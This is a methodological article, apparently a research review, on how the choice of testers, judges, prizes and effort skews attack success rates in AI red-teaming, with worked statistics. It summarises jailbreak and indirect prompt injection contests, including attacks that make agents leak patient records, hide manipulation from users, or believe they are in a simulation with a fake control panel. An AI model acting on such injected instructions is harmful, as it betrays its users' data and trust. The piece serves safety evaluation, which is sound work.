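# Selection bias in red-teaming: how the choice of testers shapes measured risk, and how to correct for it

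## What does a red-team result measure?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in ways it should not, in order to find its weaknesses. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, or an agent, which is a language model with access to tools such as e-mail, a web browser or a payment service. One tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon. Another might hide a command in an e-mail to see whether an agent reading the inbox will follow it and forward private files. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, as do government institutes, security firms and academics. The attackers can be a few hired specialists, a crowd competing for prizes, or software that writes attacks.

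Organisers first used red-teaming mainly to collect examples of failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how it is increasingly also used to produce numbers, which researchers cite as evidence that one system is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. When the attackers are people, those numbers come from a particular group of testers, called the participant pool, which rarely resembles the public that uses the system. The failure rate from a red-team exercise therefore depends on both the system and the people who attacked it.

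### Attempts, judges and findings

An attempt is one attack submitted to one system. A judge then decides whether the system's response is a failure. The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help", a classifier that flags harmful text, or a second language model with written instructions. A finding is a failure that was recorded and accepted as real during the exercise. The attack success rate (ASR), the usual headline number, is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts.

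The measured success rate depends a good deal on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 reported an attack success rate and only five developed their own definition of harm. They then scored the same model outputs with different judges. The outputs came from two of Meta's Llama models under GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters which, added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3, one classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. The two classifiers also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while human labels showed little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%). Those labels came from a single annotator, so they are only a reference point, but the gap between the classifiers does not depend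 on them.

Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) had the same difficulty. Some were unsure whether to count a response as harmful whenever the model went along with a harmful request, or only when the information was accurate and usable. One interviewee, who had run a competition with more than 2 million chats, thought it infeasible to hire people to read them all. At that scale automated judges grade most of the chats, and their errors become part of the result.

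### Three quantities from one exercise

A reader might want to learn at least three things from the exercise. Even if the judging is sound, the same data can be good evidence for one of them and poor evidence for another.

The most modest question a red-team result can answer is whether a failure can happen at all. This is an existence claim, so one reproduced example proves it, no matter who found the example, how long they took or how many others gave up. The example has to be reproduced because language models respond with some randomness, and an attack that worked once may fail the next time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that a reproduced failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. If a testing procedure produces a false alarm one time in a hundred, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by about 100.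 When the failure is rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, however many attempts were made.

Prevalence is how often a failure occurs in a stated population of users, attempts or systems. A company deciding whether to release a customer-service bot wants to know this, and so does a regulator estimating how many people a defect will reach. The population has to be specified first because prevalence depends on it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, distinguishes adversarial users, who try to get past the safeguards, from benign users who trigger harmful content by accident. According to the paper, the accidental case is probably worse even when the content is identical, yet most safety research assumes a hostile user. The frequency of accidents among ordinary customers and the frequency of success among determined attackers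 are both prevalences, but they have different target populations, meaning the users or attackers, and the systems, that the conclusion is meant to cover.

Kaur shows that testing one population reveals little about another. For example, if a failure occurs only in requests written in Zulu, an English-only test will never find it, but a service whose customers mostly write Zulu will encounter it constantly. Without some assumption connecting the test to actual use, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur also compared two standard sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the attack prompts scored about 0.18 to 0.19 with one another and only about 0.06 with the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so nobody can yet check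 whether the attack prompts resemble what malicious users send.

A red-team result can also measure how well a system holds up against the best attacker. The average attacker's success rate is of little use here. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presents public contests for roughly this purpose, as a way to assess how secure systems are under adversarial pressure. The useful figures are how often the strongest known method succeeds and how much effort it takes, and the natural unit is often a whole campaign. If an expert sends a hundred probes and shapes each one by the response to the last, that is one trial by Kaur's accounting. Counting it as a hundred trials inflates the sample size a hundredfold.

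### Estimands and threat models

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity a measurement is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the idea with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but the conclusion that the new treatment is better is a claim about future patients. The estimand is the survival rate among future patients given the treatment, and the trial's 65% is an estimate of it. An attack success rate (ASR) likewise estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under some set of circumstances, and nobody can tell whether the estimate is good until someone specifies those circumstances.

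Chouldechova and colleagues propose writing them down as a probabilistic threat model with three components:

- the success criteria, an ideal rule for whether a given response to a given request is really undesirable (the judge is only an imperfect stand-in for this rule);
- the goal distribution, which specifies what attackers want from the system and how often they want each thing;
- the conditions, covering the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

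A further choice is how to aggregate the outcomes of individual attempts into success or failure for a goal. Testers can measure how often a single attempt succeeds, or how often at least one of *K* attempts does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the second figure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which rises quickly with *K*. At *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63%.

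One of two conditions for comparing success rates is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a breach is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG, another attack method. The new method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful, while GCG got a single response. With 392 responses, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Much of the gap between 89% and 31% may therefore come from the number of tries. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

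Measurement validity, the other condition, means that each rate really does estimate its estimand. It can fail at the requests. In one published test set of supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten on political activities and found one whose answer would clearly break the provider's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly harmless. It can also fail at the judge. If α is the true success probability, the rate to expect is

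expected ASR = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

In the paper's example, two systems both have α = 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. Low rates are even more sensitive to judge error. If α is 1% and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses, the expected ASR is 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the apparent successes are mistakes.

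The framework comes from work on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The attacker in that work is often an algorithm that anyone can rerun. The framework gives the goals a probability distribution but treats the attacker's skill and persistence as fixed conditions. These conditions deserve more attention than the paper gives them when the testers are human, because changing the testers changes the estimand even if the system, the goals and the judge stay the same. Kaur similarly says that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it also depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling.

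### One competition, two correct figures

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results of the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and was then the largest public exercise of its kind. Participants attacked agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated situations, each with a specific behaviour to bring about. In one, an agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to make it disclose the records of someone other than the current user. The platform hid the models' names. Automated judges ruled first, and experts from the British government's AI Security Institute could hear appeals. Prizes totalled $171,800, awarded partly for the number of successful attacks and partly for speed and being first.

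Gray Swan (2025), the company that hosted the contest, counted 1,800,000 attempts and 62,000 successes, an attack success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. Zou and colleagues also report a 100% success rate by behaviour, because participants repeatedly elicited every target behaviour from every model. The same agents can therefore sound fairly robust or defenceless, depending on which figure is quoted.

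Both are right, because even a low success rate per attempt can produce the 100% figure when there are enough attempts. Twenty-two models and 44 behaviours make 968 pairs. If the participants had spread their attempts evenly, which they didn't have to do, each pair would have received about 1,860. With that many independent tries, an attack that works only once in 400 attempts has a 99% chance of working at least once. If every model faced every behaviour, the 100% figure shows that all 968 failures are possible, but not how often any of them would occur in ordinary use.

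We can't learn that from the 3.4% either. It is an average over the attempts that almost 2,000 people chose to make under contest rules, against agents they chose, and it includes both clumsy first tries and polished attacks that people reused because they had already worked. The figure also depends on the denominator. Zou and colleagues report an overall average of 12.7% from the same contest, counting user sessions instead of single attempts.

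Zou and colleagues' follow-up test better measures how well the agents withstand the best attackers. They selected 4,700 successful attacks from the contest and replayed them against 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the models failed on between 20% and 60% of the behaviours. With ten queries, most models failed on nearly all of them. These rates roughly measure what a well-informed attacker could do to an agent in the spring of 2025, but they can't be used to estimate prevalence, because every attack in the set had already succeeded somewhere. Zou and colleagues say such attacks matter because a single successful exploit can compromise a whole system.

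These figures are for models of that time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. In a successor contest, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 newer models and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Every model again failed at least once, but attack success rates ranged from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed on all 37 behaviours in the final count, to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, which failed on 13. The claim that every behaviour can be obtained from every model held in 2025 but not in the later contest.

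The overall rate in the second contest works out at 3.2%, but it can't be meaningfully compared with the 3.4% from the first, because the tasks, models and people were different. In the second contest, attackers had to plant instructions in material that the agent read, such as a web page or a file, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the manipulation from its user. In the first, attackers could talk to the agent directly, and there was no general requirement of concealment. The second contest's rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could look at a response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and dividing the successes by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as real-world attack frequencies. Their attackers could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim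 for, advantages that a real attacker would seldom have.

### Selection bias and the weighted sum

Selection bias is systematic error that arises because the people or systems studied differ from the target population in ways that affect the result. More data does not remove it. Ten times as many attempts from the same kind of participant would make a contest's estimate more precise but leave it just as biased.

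For testers, one formula captures the problem. Divide the target population into groups that differ in how easily they make the system fail, for instance ordinary users, keen amateurs and professional attackers. Then

population rate = sum over all groups of (share of the group × success rate of the group).

In symbols, *R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the target population and *r*ᵢ is its success rate. If the conclusion is about attempts, *w*ᵢ must be the group's share of attempts, because a small group of very persistent people can make a large share of them. A red-team exercise produces a sum of the same form, but its weights are *v*ᵢ, group *i*'s share of the exercise's attempts. The makeup of the tester pool therefore introduces an error of Σ(*v*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ.

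A red-team exercise overestimates the overall success rate when skilled attackers make a larger share of the attempts than they do in the target population and succeed more often than others. This bias grows with the excess share of skilled attackers and with the gap between their success rate and everyone else's. It disappears if all groups succeed equally often or if the mix of testers matches the population. The same pool may underestimate the success rate for a population of professional criminals, because it may contain too few experts to represent them.

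Effort allocation, the way attempts are spread over testers, systems and tasks, affects the result through the same kind of sum, with systems or tasks in place of user groups. Dziemian and colleagues gave the models random false names for each participant and listed them in the order of those names, so that a famous model would not attract extra attacks.

The formula needs each group's success rate and its share in the outside world. A red-team exercise can supply only the success rates, and only for the groups that took part. Ordinary users who have agreed to try to break a chatbot are no longer using it in the ordinary way, so the success rate of non-experts in a contest is a poor substitute for the rate at which customers run into failures by accident. Estimating the rate of accidental failures requires field testing, in which researchers observe people who use the system normally and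 have no instruction to attack it.

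## Who takes part in red-team exercises, and who produces the findings?

The size of the selection error depends on each group's share of the attempts in a red-team exercise. Organisers rarely set those shares directly. They choose where to advertise, whom to admit and what to pay for, and participants decide how long to keep going. Most of these choices favour people who are good at breaking AI systems.

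Several groups of testers can examine the same system before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model that anyone can download and run, covers a public bug bounty, external red-teaming, and internal red-teaming by people and software.

### Paid crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early pool of testers in unusual detail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 324 people in the United States. Of these, 307 came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. They tried to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation, then rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks and, by their own ratings, succeeded about 35% of the time. The models are long out of date, so the success rates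 are only of historical interest, but the information about the testers is still useful.

Workers did not have to pass a skill test to join. Participation depended mostly on who used these platforms, had the time and could tolerate offensive text, which Anthropic warned people about before they started. The pool still differed from the public. Among the 115 of 324 workers who completed a survey, 66% had at least a college degree, about twice the national share of 32.9%.

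Pay influenced what the workers did. Those on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so working faster raised their hourly pay. Some of them reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group of people, and changed only the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues regard such attacks as low-quality data. They also distort a success rate, because a single idea can be counted hundreds of times.

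The crowd workers also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw none that asked for a harmful program, although the models had been trained partly on computer code. Some workers requested instructions for making bombs or drugs, but may not have known enough chemistry to judge the answers. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, succeeded by asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, an attack absent from the workers' data. Pools of testers can therefore differ in which failures they find, as well as in how often they succeed.

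### Bounty hunters and contestants

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so it tends to attract people who look for flaws as a job or a hobby. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added classifiers that block dangerous material in requests and answers. They had to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Anthropic set ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of them the jailbreak got the model to answer.

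Anthropic received 800 applications. The form asked about experience with jailbreaking and included open-ended questions, and another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, including the highest-scoring applicants and six people it had found by other routes. Applicants described themselves as "new and looking to get started", as part-timers or hobbyists, or as full-time bug-bounty hunters. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and a fair number were full-time bug-bounty hunters. These experience levels are self-reported, but self-reports can be informative. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people who reported the most expertise generally scored highest in a cybersecurity contest.

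Sharma and colleagues estimate that only 183 of the 405 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant if those people did nearly all the work. The participants filed 113 reports, and 85 remained after inapplicable, off-topic and superseded ones were removed. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

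This selection suited Anthropic's purpose, which was to learn whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak. A failure by experienced people who worked for days is better evidence than a failure by novices who worked for an hour. The evidence is still limited because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, their participants represent only a subset of potential adversaries. Screening for ethics is sensible, but it almost certainly also excludes some of the people the safeguards exist to stop.

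As with the crowdworkers, the payment scheme affected the attacks, since a prize attracts skilled people but also gives them a reason to use their skill on the scoring system. The grading compared each answer with a list of expected terms and topics. The main strategies in the highest-rated reports were rephrasing a dangerous question as an innocent one and drawing out very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mainly exploited the grading rather than defeating the safeguards.

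Open competitions admit anyone who registers, so the tasks determine who produces findings. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest from September 2025 with 11 challenges, such as extracting protected data from a chatbot. Of 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all 11. The paper calls the 217 "active" participants and gives many of its results as shares of that group.

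Counting only registrants with at least one solve as "active" makes the introductory challenge look much easier. Its 213 solvers were 98.2% of active participants but 42.3% of all registrants. The success rate among people who tried it lies somewhere between these figures, because the 287 registrants without a solve may include some who never started as well as some who tried and failed.

The last and hardest challenge had 74 solvers, or 14.7% of registrants, 34.1% of active participants and 43.5% of the 170 who opened it. All 124 participants who finished with at least ten solves opened it, and 73 of them solved it. Of the other 93 active participants, only 46 opened it and one solved it. Weaker participants often didn't open the challenge, so the 43.5% success rate comes from a stronger group than the one that entered the contest.

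Prizes probably strengthen this effect, because experts with a good chance of winning have more reason to keep going than novices with little chance. The indirect prompt injection competition of 2026 offered $40,000 in total, and the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge of 2025 offered more than four times as much. Neither contest had a comparison group without prizes, so the size of the prizes' effect is unknown.

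### In-house and contracted teams

Employees and contractors get into the pool by being hired. They aren't always the most expert testers, and some are fairly new to the work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including in-house testers, outsourced testers, product managers and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming, and the most experienced had four years. Their average age was 26, and two of the 17 were women. Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, so these proportions can't be applied to the whole profession.

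Hiring also selects for background. Ren and colleagues report a lack of user-centred red-teaming in the organisations they studied, and say that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. A young technical team may be good at deliberate attacks but have little idea how a frightened teenager or a confused pensioner would talk to the same chatbot. Such a team could overestimate how often ordinary users would cause failures deliberately, and miss most of the failures they would cause by accident.

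### How the filters add up

A simple calculation shows how several modest filters can transform a pool. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users are skilled attackers, so the odds of picking one at random are 1 to 99. A filter that keeps skilled people *k* times as often as others multiplies those odds by *k*. With invented but plausible values:

| Stage | Skilled people favoured by | Odds | Skilled share |
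|---|---|---|---|
| All users | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Sign up for the exercise | 20 times | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Pass the screening | 2 times | 40 to 99 | 29% |
| Stay active | 2 times | 80 to 99 | 45% |
| Attempts, if skilled people each make more | 5 times | 400 to 99 | 80% |

The first four rows count people, and the last row counts attempts. A group that makes up 1% of users makes 80% of the attempts, although the organisers preferred skilled applicants by only a factor of two. In the weighted sum from the previous section, this group would have a weight of 0.80 in the exercise, but only 0.01 in the population if everyone outside the exercise made the same number of attempts.

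Published numbers can't yet replace the invented ones, because they show how many people left at each stage but little about how skilled those people were. Anthropic's bounty went from 800 applications to 405 invitations and about 183 active participants. The HackerOne contest went from 504 registrants to 217 who solved at least one challenge and 72 who solved them all. Nobody can know how the applicants Anthropic turned away would have performed, because they never attacked the system. The contest data come closest to measuring skill, since they show that people with fewer solves were less likely to try the final challenge and almost never solved it when they did.

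Some filters instead leave a pool with fewer skilled attackers. A full-time bounty hunter has little reason to spend an afternoon on Mechanical Turk for $9 a task, so a low-paid crowd probably loses its best potential attackers before the exercise starts. Payment per task also retains people who work quickly, who may not be the people who attack well. A crowdworker pool may therefore have a lower success rate than a contest pool, but this doesn't make it representative of ordinary users.

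### A few people make most of the attempts

Testers in a pool contribute very unequally. In Anthropic's crowdworker study, about 50 of roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks. That averages more than 600 attacks each for the busiest 50 and fewer than 30 each for the rest.

The 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection, which had 464 participants and 271,588 attempts, was even more lopsided. Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, whether they counted attempts, submissions for judging or successes, a pattern they describe as a Pareto distribution. The 50 busiest people made around 4,800 attempts each on average, compared with around 80 for the other 414.

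Dziemian and colleagues say this suggests that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Their influence is clear, but the figures don't show that they succeeded more often per attempt. The 50 people with the most attempts made about 88% of all attempts. They had at most about 88% of the successes, because no group of 50 had more. Their success rate was therefore close to the overall average or below it. Since the percentages are approximate, their rate could have been somewhat higher than everyone else's, but not ten times higher.

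One possible reason is that persistent attackers spend much of their time on the hardest targets, where even a very good attacker usually fails. Another is that they try many rough variants before they find one that works. Either way, the number of attempts someone makes is a poor measure of skill. Ganguli and colleagues counted each worker's attacks and separately estimated how effective each worker was, and they found large differences in both.

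A small group also limits the variety of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for families of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation and giving it a fake control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three families also came from a single person, while nine people contributed to the fifth. The organisers had removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but a copy with a few words changed still counted as a new attempt.

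### Does unequal effort explain the differences between models?

If a few people produce most of the data, a model could look weak just because they concentrated on it. Dziemian and colleagues think this is unlikely, because between 130 and 160 different people attacked most of the models, and a model's attack success rate did not clearly correlate with the number of people who attacked it. They conclude that the models themselves differ in robustness.

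The evidence rules out the explanation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly because far more people attacked it, but it is weaker evidence about effort. A count of attackers gives the same weight to someone who made five attempts and someone who made five thousand, and the heavy attackers dominated this contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro faced about 19,600 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 faced 12,000. With only 13 models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate link could easily go unnoticed.

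A replay experiment gives better support for the ranking. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that can't process images. Every model therefore faced nearly the same attacks, and no participant could choose where to focus. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, failing on 2.5% of the attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last. It failed on 45%, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Nova 1 Premier, even though more of the replayed attacks came from successes against Gemini than against any other model. The top of the ranking therefore seems secure, but Gemini's wide margin at the bottom of the original ranking may partly reflect who attacked it and how.

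Ganguli and colleagues had a stronger design for comparing models because they assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they were attacking. They also fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline (a random intercept) and adjusted for how harmful the worker's goal was and which platform the worker came from. The main comparisons between models still held after this adjustment.

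With that check, a contest may rank systems reasonably well and still give a poor estimate of how often any of them fails. Suppose one very good attacker tests two models equally and raises the attack success rate on both by ten percentage points. The difference between the models stays the same, but both rates are ten points too high for a population without such attackers.

### One pool, two averages

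The measured level of risk changes when the testers who make the most attempts are also the most successful. In a hypothetical exercise, fifty people make 1,000 attempts against one system, and the five most successful people make more than half of them.

| Group | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy contributors | 5 | 600 | 120 | 20% | 120 |
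| Everyone else | 45 | 400 | about 9 | 2% | 8 |
| Whole pool | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 12.8% | 128 |

The pooled success rate is 128 divided by 1,000, or 12.8%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attempt from this exercise succeeded. Averaging each person's success rate instead gives (5 × 20% + 45 × 2%) ÷ 50 = 3.8%, which is the chance of success if we first choose a person at random and then choose one of that person's attempts at random. The pooled rate will badly mislead a reader who wants to know about a typical participant, because the five heavy contributors produced 94% of the findings.

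The gap between the two averages has a simple form:

pooled rate − average per person = covariance of attempts and success rate ÷ mean attempts per person.

The covariance is positive when people who try more also succeed more often. In the example it is 1.8, and dividing by 20 gives 0.09, the nine percentage points between 3.8% and 12.8%. If persistence and success rate were unrelated, the two averages would be equal, however unequally people contributed. In the competition, the busiest 50 people did little or no better per attempt than everyone else, which suggests that the relation can be weak in practice. An organiser can easily check this by publishing both averages.

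The pooled rate can also change without any change in the system or in anyone's skill. If the five heavy contributors had continued to 1,200 attempts at the same rate of success, the pooled rate would have been 15.5%. If none of them had taken part, it would have been 2%. The average per person stays at 3.8% in the first case but falls to 2% in the second, so averaging by person corrects for how long testers persist but not for who takes part.

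### How much information is in 1,000 attempts?

Repeated attempts by the same people also make a success rate less precise than it looks, because the usual margin-of-error formula assumes that attempts are independent. One person's attempts share that person's skill, habits and favourite templates, so their hundredth attempt adds less information than the first attempt by someone new.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate compared with simple random sampling. A cluster here is the set of attempts by one person. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for clusters of equal size:

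design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is the within-person correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. At *ρ* = 0, two attempts by one person are no more alike than two attempts by different people. At *ρ* = 1, each person either always succeeds or always fails. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

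If the 50 people had each made 20 attempts and *ρ* were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8. The 1,000 attempts would then be equivalent to about 208 independent ones.

Unequal contributions make matters worse. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* suggests using the average cluster size as a reasonable approximation when sizes differ. The average is 20 in both versions of the example, so this shortcut would again give 208. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that, when the correlation is positive, the plain average understates the variance, and replaces it with a size-biased mean:

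size-biased mean = sum of (attempts per person)² ÷ total attempts.

The size-biased mean is the average number of attempts made by the person behind a randomly chosen attempt. In the example, a randomly chosen attempt has a 60% chance of coming from someone who made 120 attempts and a 40% chance of coming from someone who made about nine, so the size-biased mean is about 75.6. The design effect becomes 1 + 0.2 × 74.6 = 15.9, and the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 63 independent ones.

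The usual 95% margin of error for the pooled rate of 12.8% would be about ±2 percentage points with 1,000 independent attempts. It grows to about ±4.5 points with the equal split and about ±8 points with the uneven one, which gives a range of about 5% to 21%. That range doesn't include any error from choosing the wrong testers.

The result depends heavily on the correlation, which organisers would have to estimate from their own data:

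| Within-person correlation | Effective attempts, equal split | Effective attempts, uneven split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 725 | 401 |
| 0.08 | 397 | 144 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 63 |
| 1 | 50 | 13 |

The example assumes that everyone in a group has the same success rate, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that people within each group also differ considerably, as real people do. The last row corresponds to Kaur's rule of counting an expert's whole campaign as a single trial. With the uneven split, even 50 campaigns count as only 13, because five of them carry most of the weight in the pooled rate.

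The figure of 63 is approximate because the formula in *The Exceedance Design Effect* assumes that the number of attempts a person makes is unrelated to the outcome. In this example, the people who make the most attempts are also the successful ones, and according to the paper, such cases need a separate analysis. Resampling people, each with all their attempts, and recalculating the rate each time would avoid the formula, but the answer would still be rough because only five people supply most of the data.

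More attempts from the same people hardly raise the effective number. If all 50 made ten times as many attempts in the same proportions, the total would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, but the effective number would rise only from about 63 to about 66.

The same arithmetic suggests that the margins of error reported for large competitions may be too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% for scenarios in which the agent used software tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow corresponds to roughly 90,000 independent attempts, so it seems to make little or no allowance for the similarity of attempts by the same person. For the contest as a whole, suppose that the top 50 people shared 88% of the attempts equally and the other 414 shared the rest equally, which understates the real inequality. Even if the correlation between attempts by the same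 person were only 0.02, the 271,588 attempts would be worth about 3,200 independent ones, and the margin of error on the overall rate of 3.2% would grow from about ±0.07 to ±0.6 percentage points.

This should affect comparisons between models less if the same people made similar shares of the attacks on each model. A skilled attacker would then raise both models' rates, and much of the effect would cancel out. The published count of 130 to 160 attackers per model doesn't show whether the same people attacked each model.

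## How much more often do skilled attackers succeed than ordinary users?

A skewed tester pool distorts a success rate only if its members succeed more or less often than the people they represent. One way to express this gap is the expert-to-novice ratio, the experts' success rate divided by the novices' when both attack the same system with the same goal and judge. Very little research has measured this ratio. The closest studies rely on self-rated experts, use random chance instead of novices as the baseline, or report scores instead of success rates.

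### Unlimited tries can hide a skill gap

The most direct comparison dates from the early days of ChatGPT. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 "novices" rated themselves 5 or lower, and the 46 "experts" 6 or higher. Half the novices and half the experts could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the rest had to work alone, which made four groups of 23. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They could make as many attempts as they liked and stop at any time.

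Annotators graded each response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer, and Yu and colleagues calculated each participant's best score and total score. Experts reached a best score of 2 or 3 more often than novices, some of whom never scored above 0, and experts' totals were generally higher. The paper plots these results for the four groups but does not state the underlying numbers, so it gives no expert-to-novice ratio. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to the best score (the reported *p* is 0.12; the test statistic corresponds to about 0.15, which is also not significant). Yu and colleagues did not report a significance test for expertise.

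In their abstract, they nevertheless write that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise". Both statements can be true, because a best score after unlimited tries reveals little about success per attempt. Suppose an expert succeeds on 20% of attempts and a novice on 2%, and that attempts are independent:

| Attempts allowed | Expert succeeds at least once | Novice succeeds at least once | Ratio |
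|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 4.9 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 200 | almost 100% | 98% | 1.0 |

The ratio falls from 10 to 1 across the rows, even though nobody's skill changes. Yu and colleagues' participants made at least 766 failed attempts, an average of more than eight each, so persistence probably narrowed the gap in best scores.

Some of the experts' advantage was also knowledge that a novice learns within minutes. Of the 46 novices, 39 asked for the fake story without disguising the request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and every undisguised request failed. A failed first attempt halves the per-attempt success rate of someone who succeeds on the second, but it doesn't affect that person's best score.

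The study's "experts" were only moderately informed. Yu and colleagues say that few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, and that such people might have behaved differently. The novices also differed from ordinary users, since all of them had used ChatGPT, the researchers had explained jailbreaking to them, and nobody in the study was older than 45. The comparison therefore probably understates the gap between a professional attacker and a typical customer. The study was also small. If 90% of 46 experts succeeded at least once, a standard test would have at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if the novices' share were about 67% or lower.

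Novices succeeded less often than experts, but they came up with a jailbreak pattern that wasn't among the ten Yu and colleagues had identified in 448 prompts from the internet. Every participant who used the new pattern got at least one detailed response. Experts mostly imitated prompts they already knew, and Yu and colleagues suggest that novices' attempts were more varied because novices had seen fewer examples.

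### Why rates from separate studies don't give a ratio

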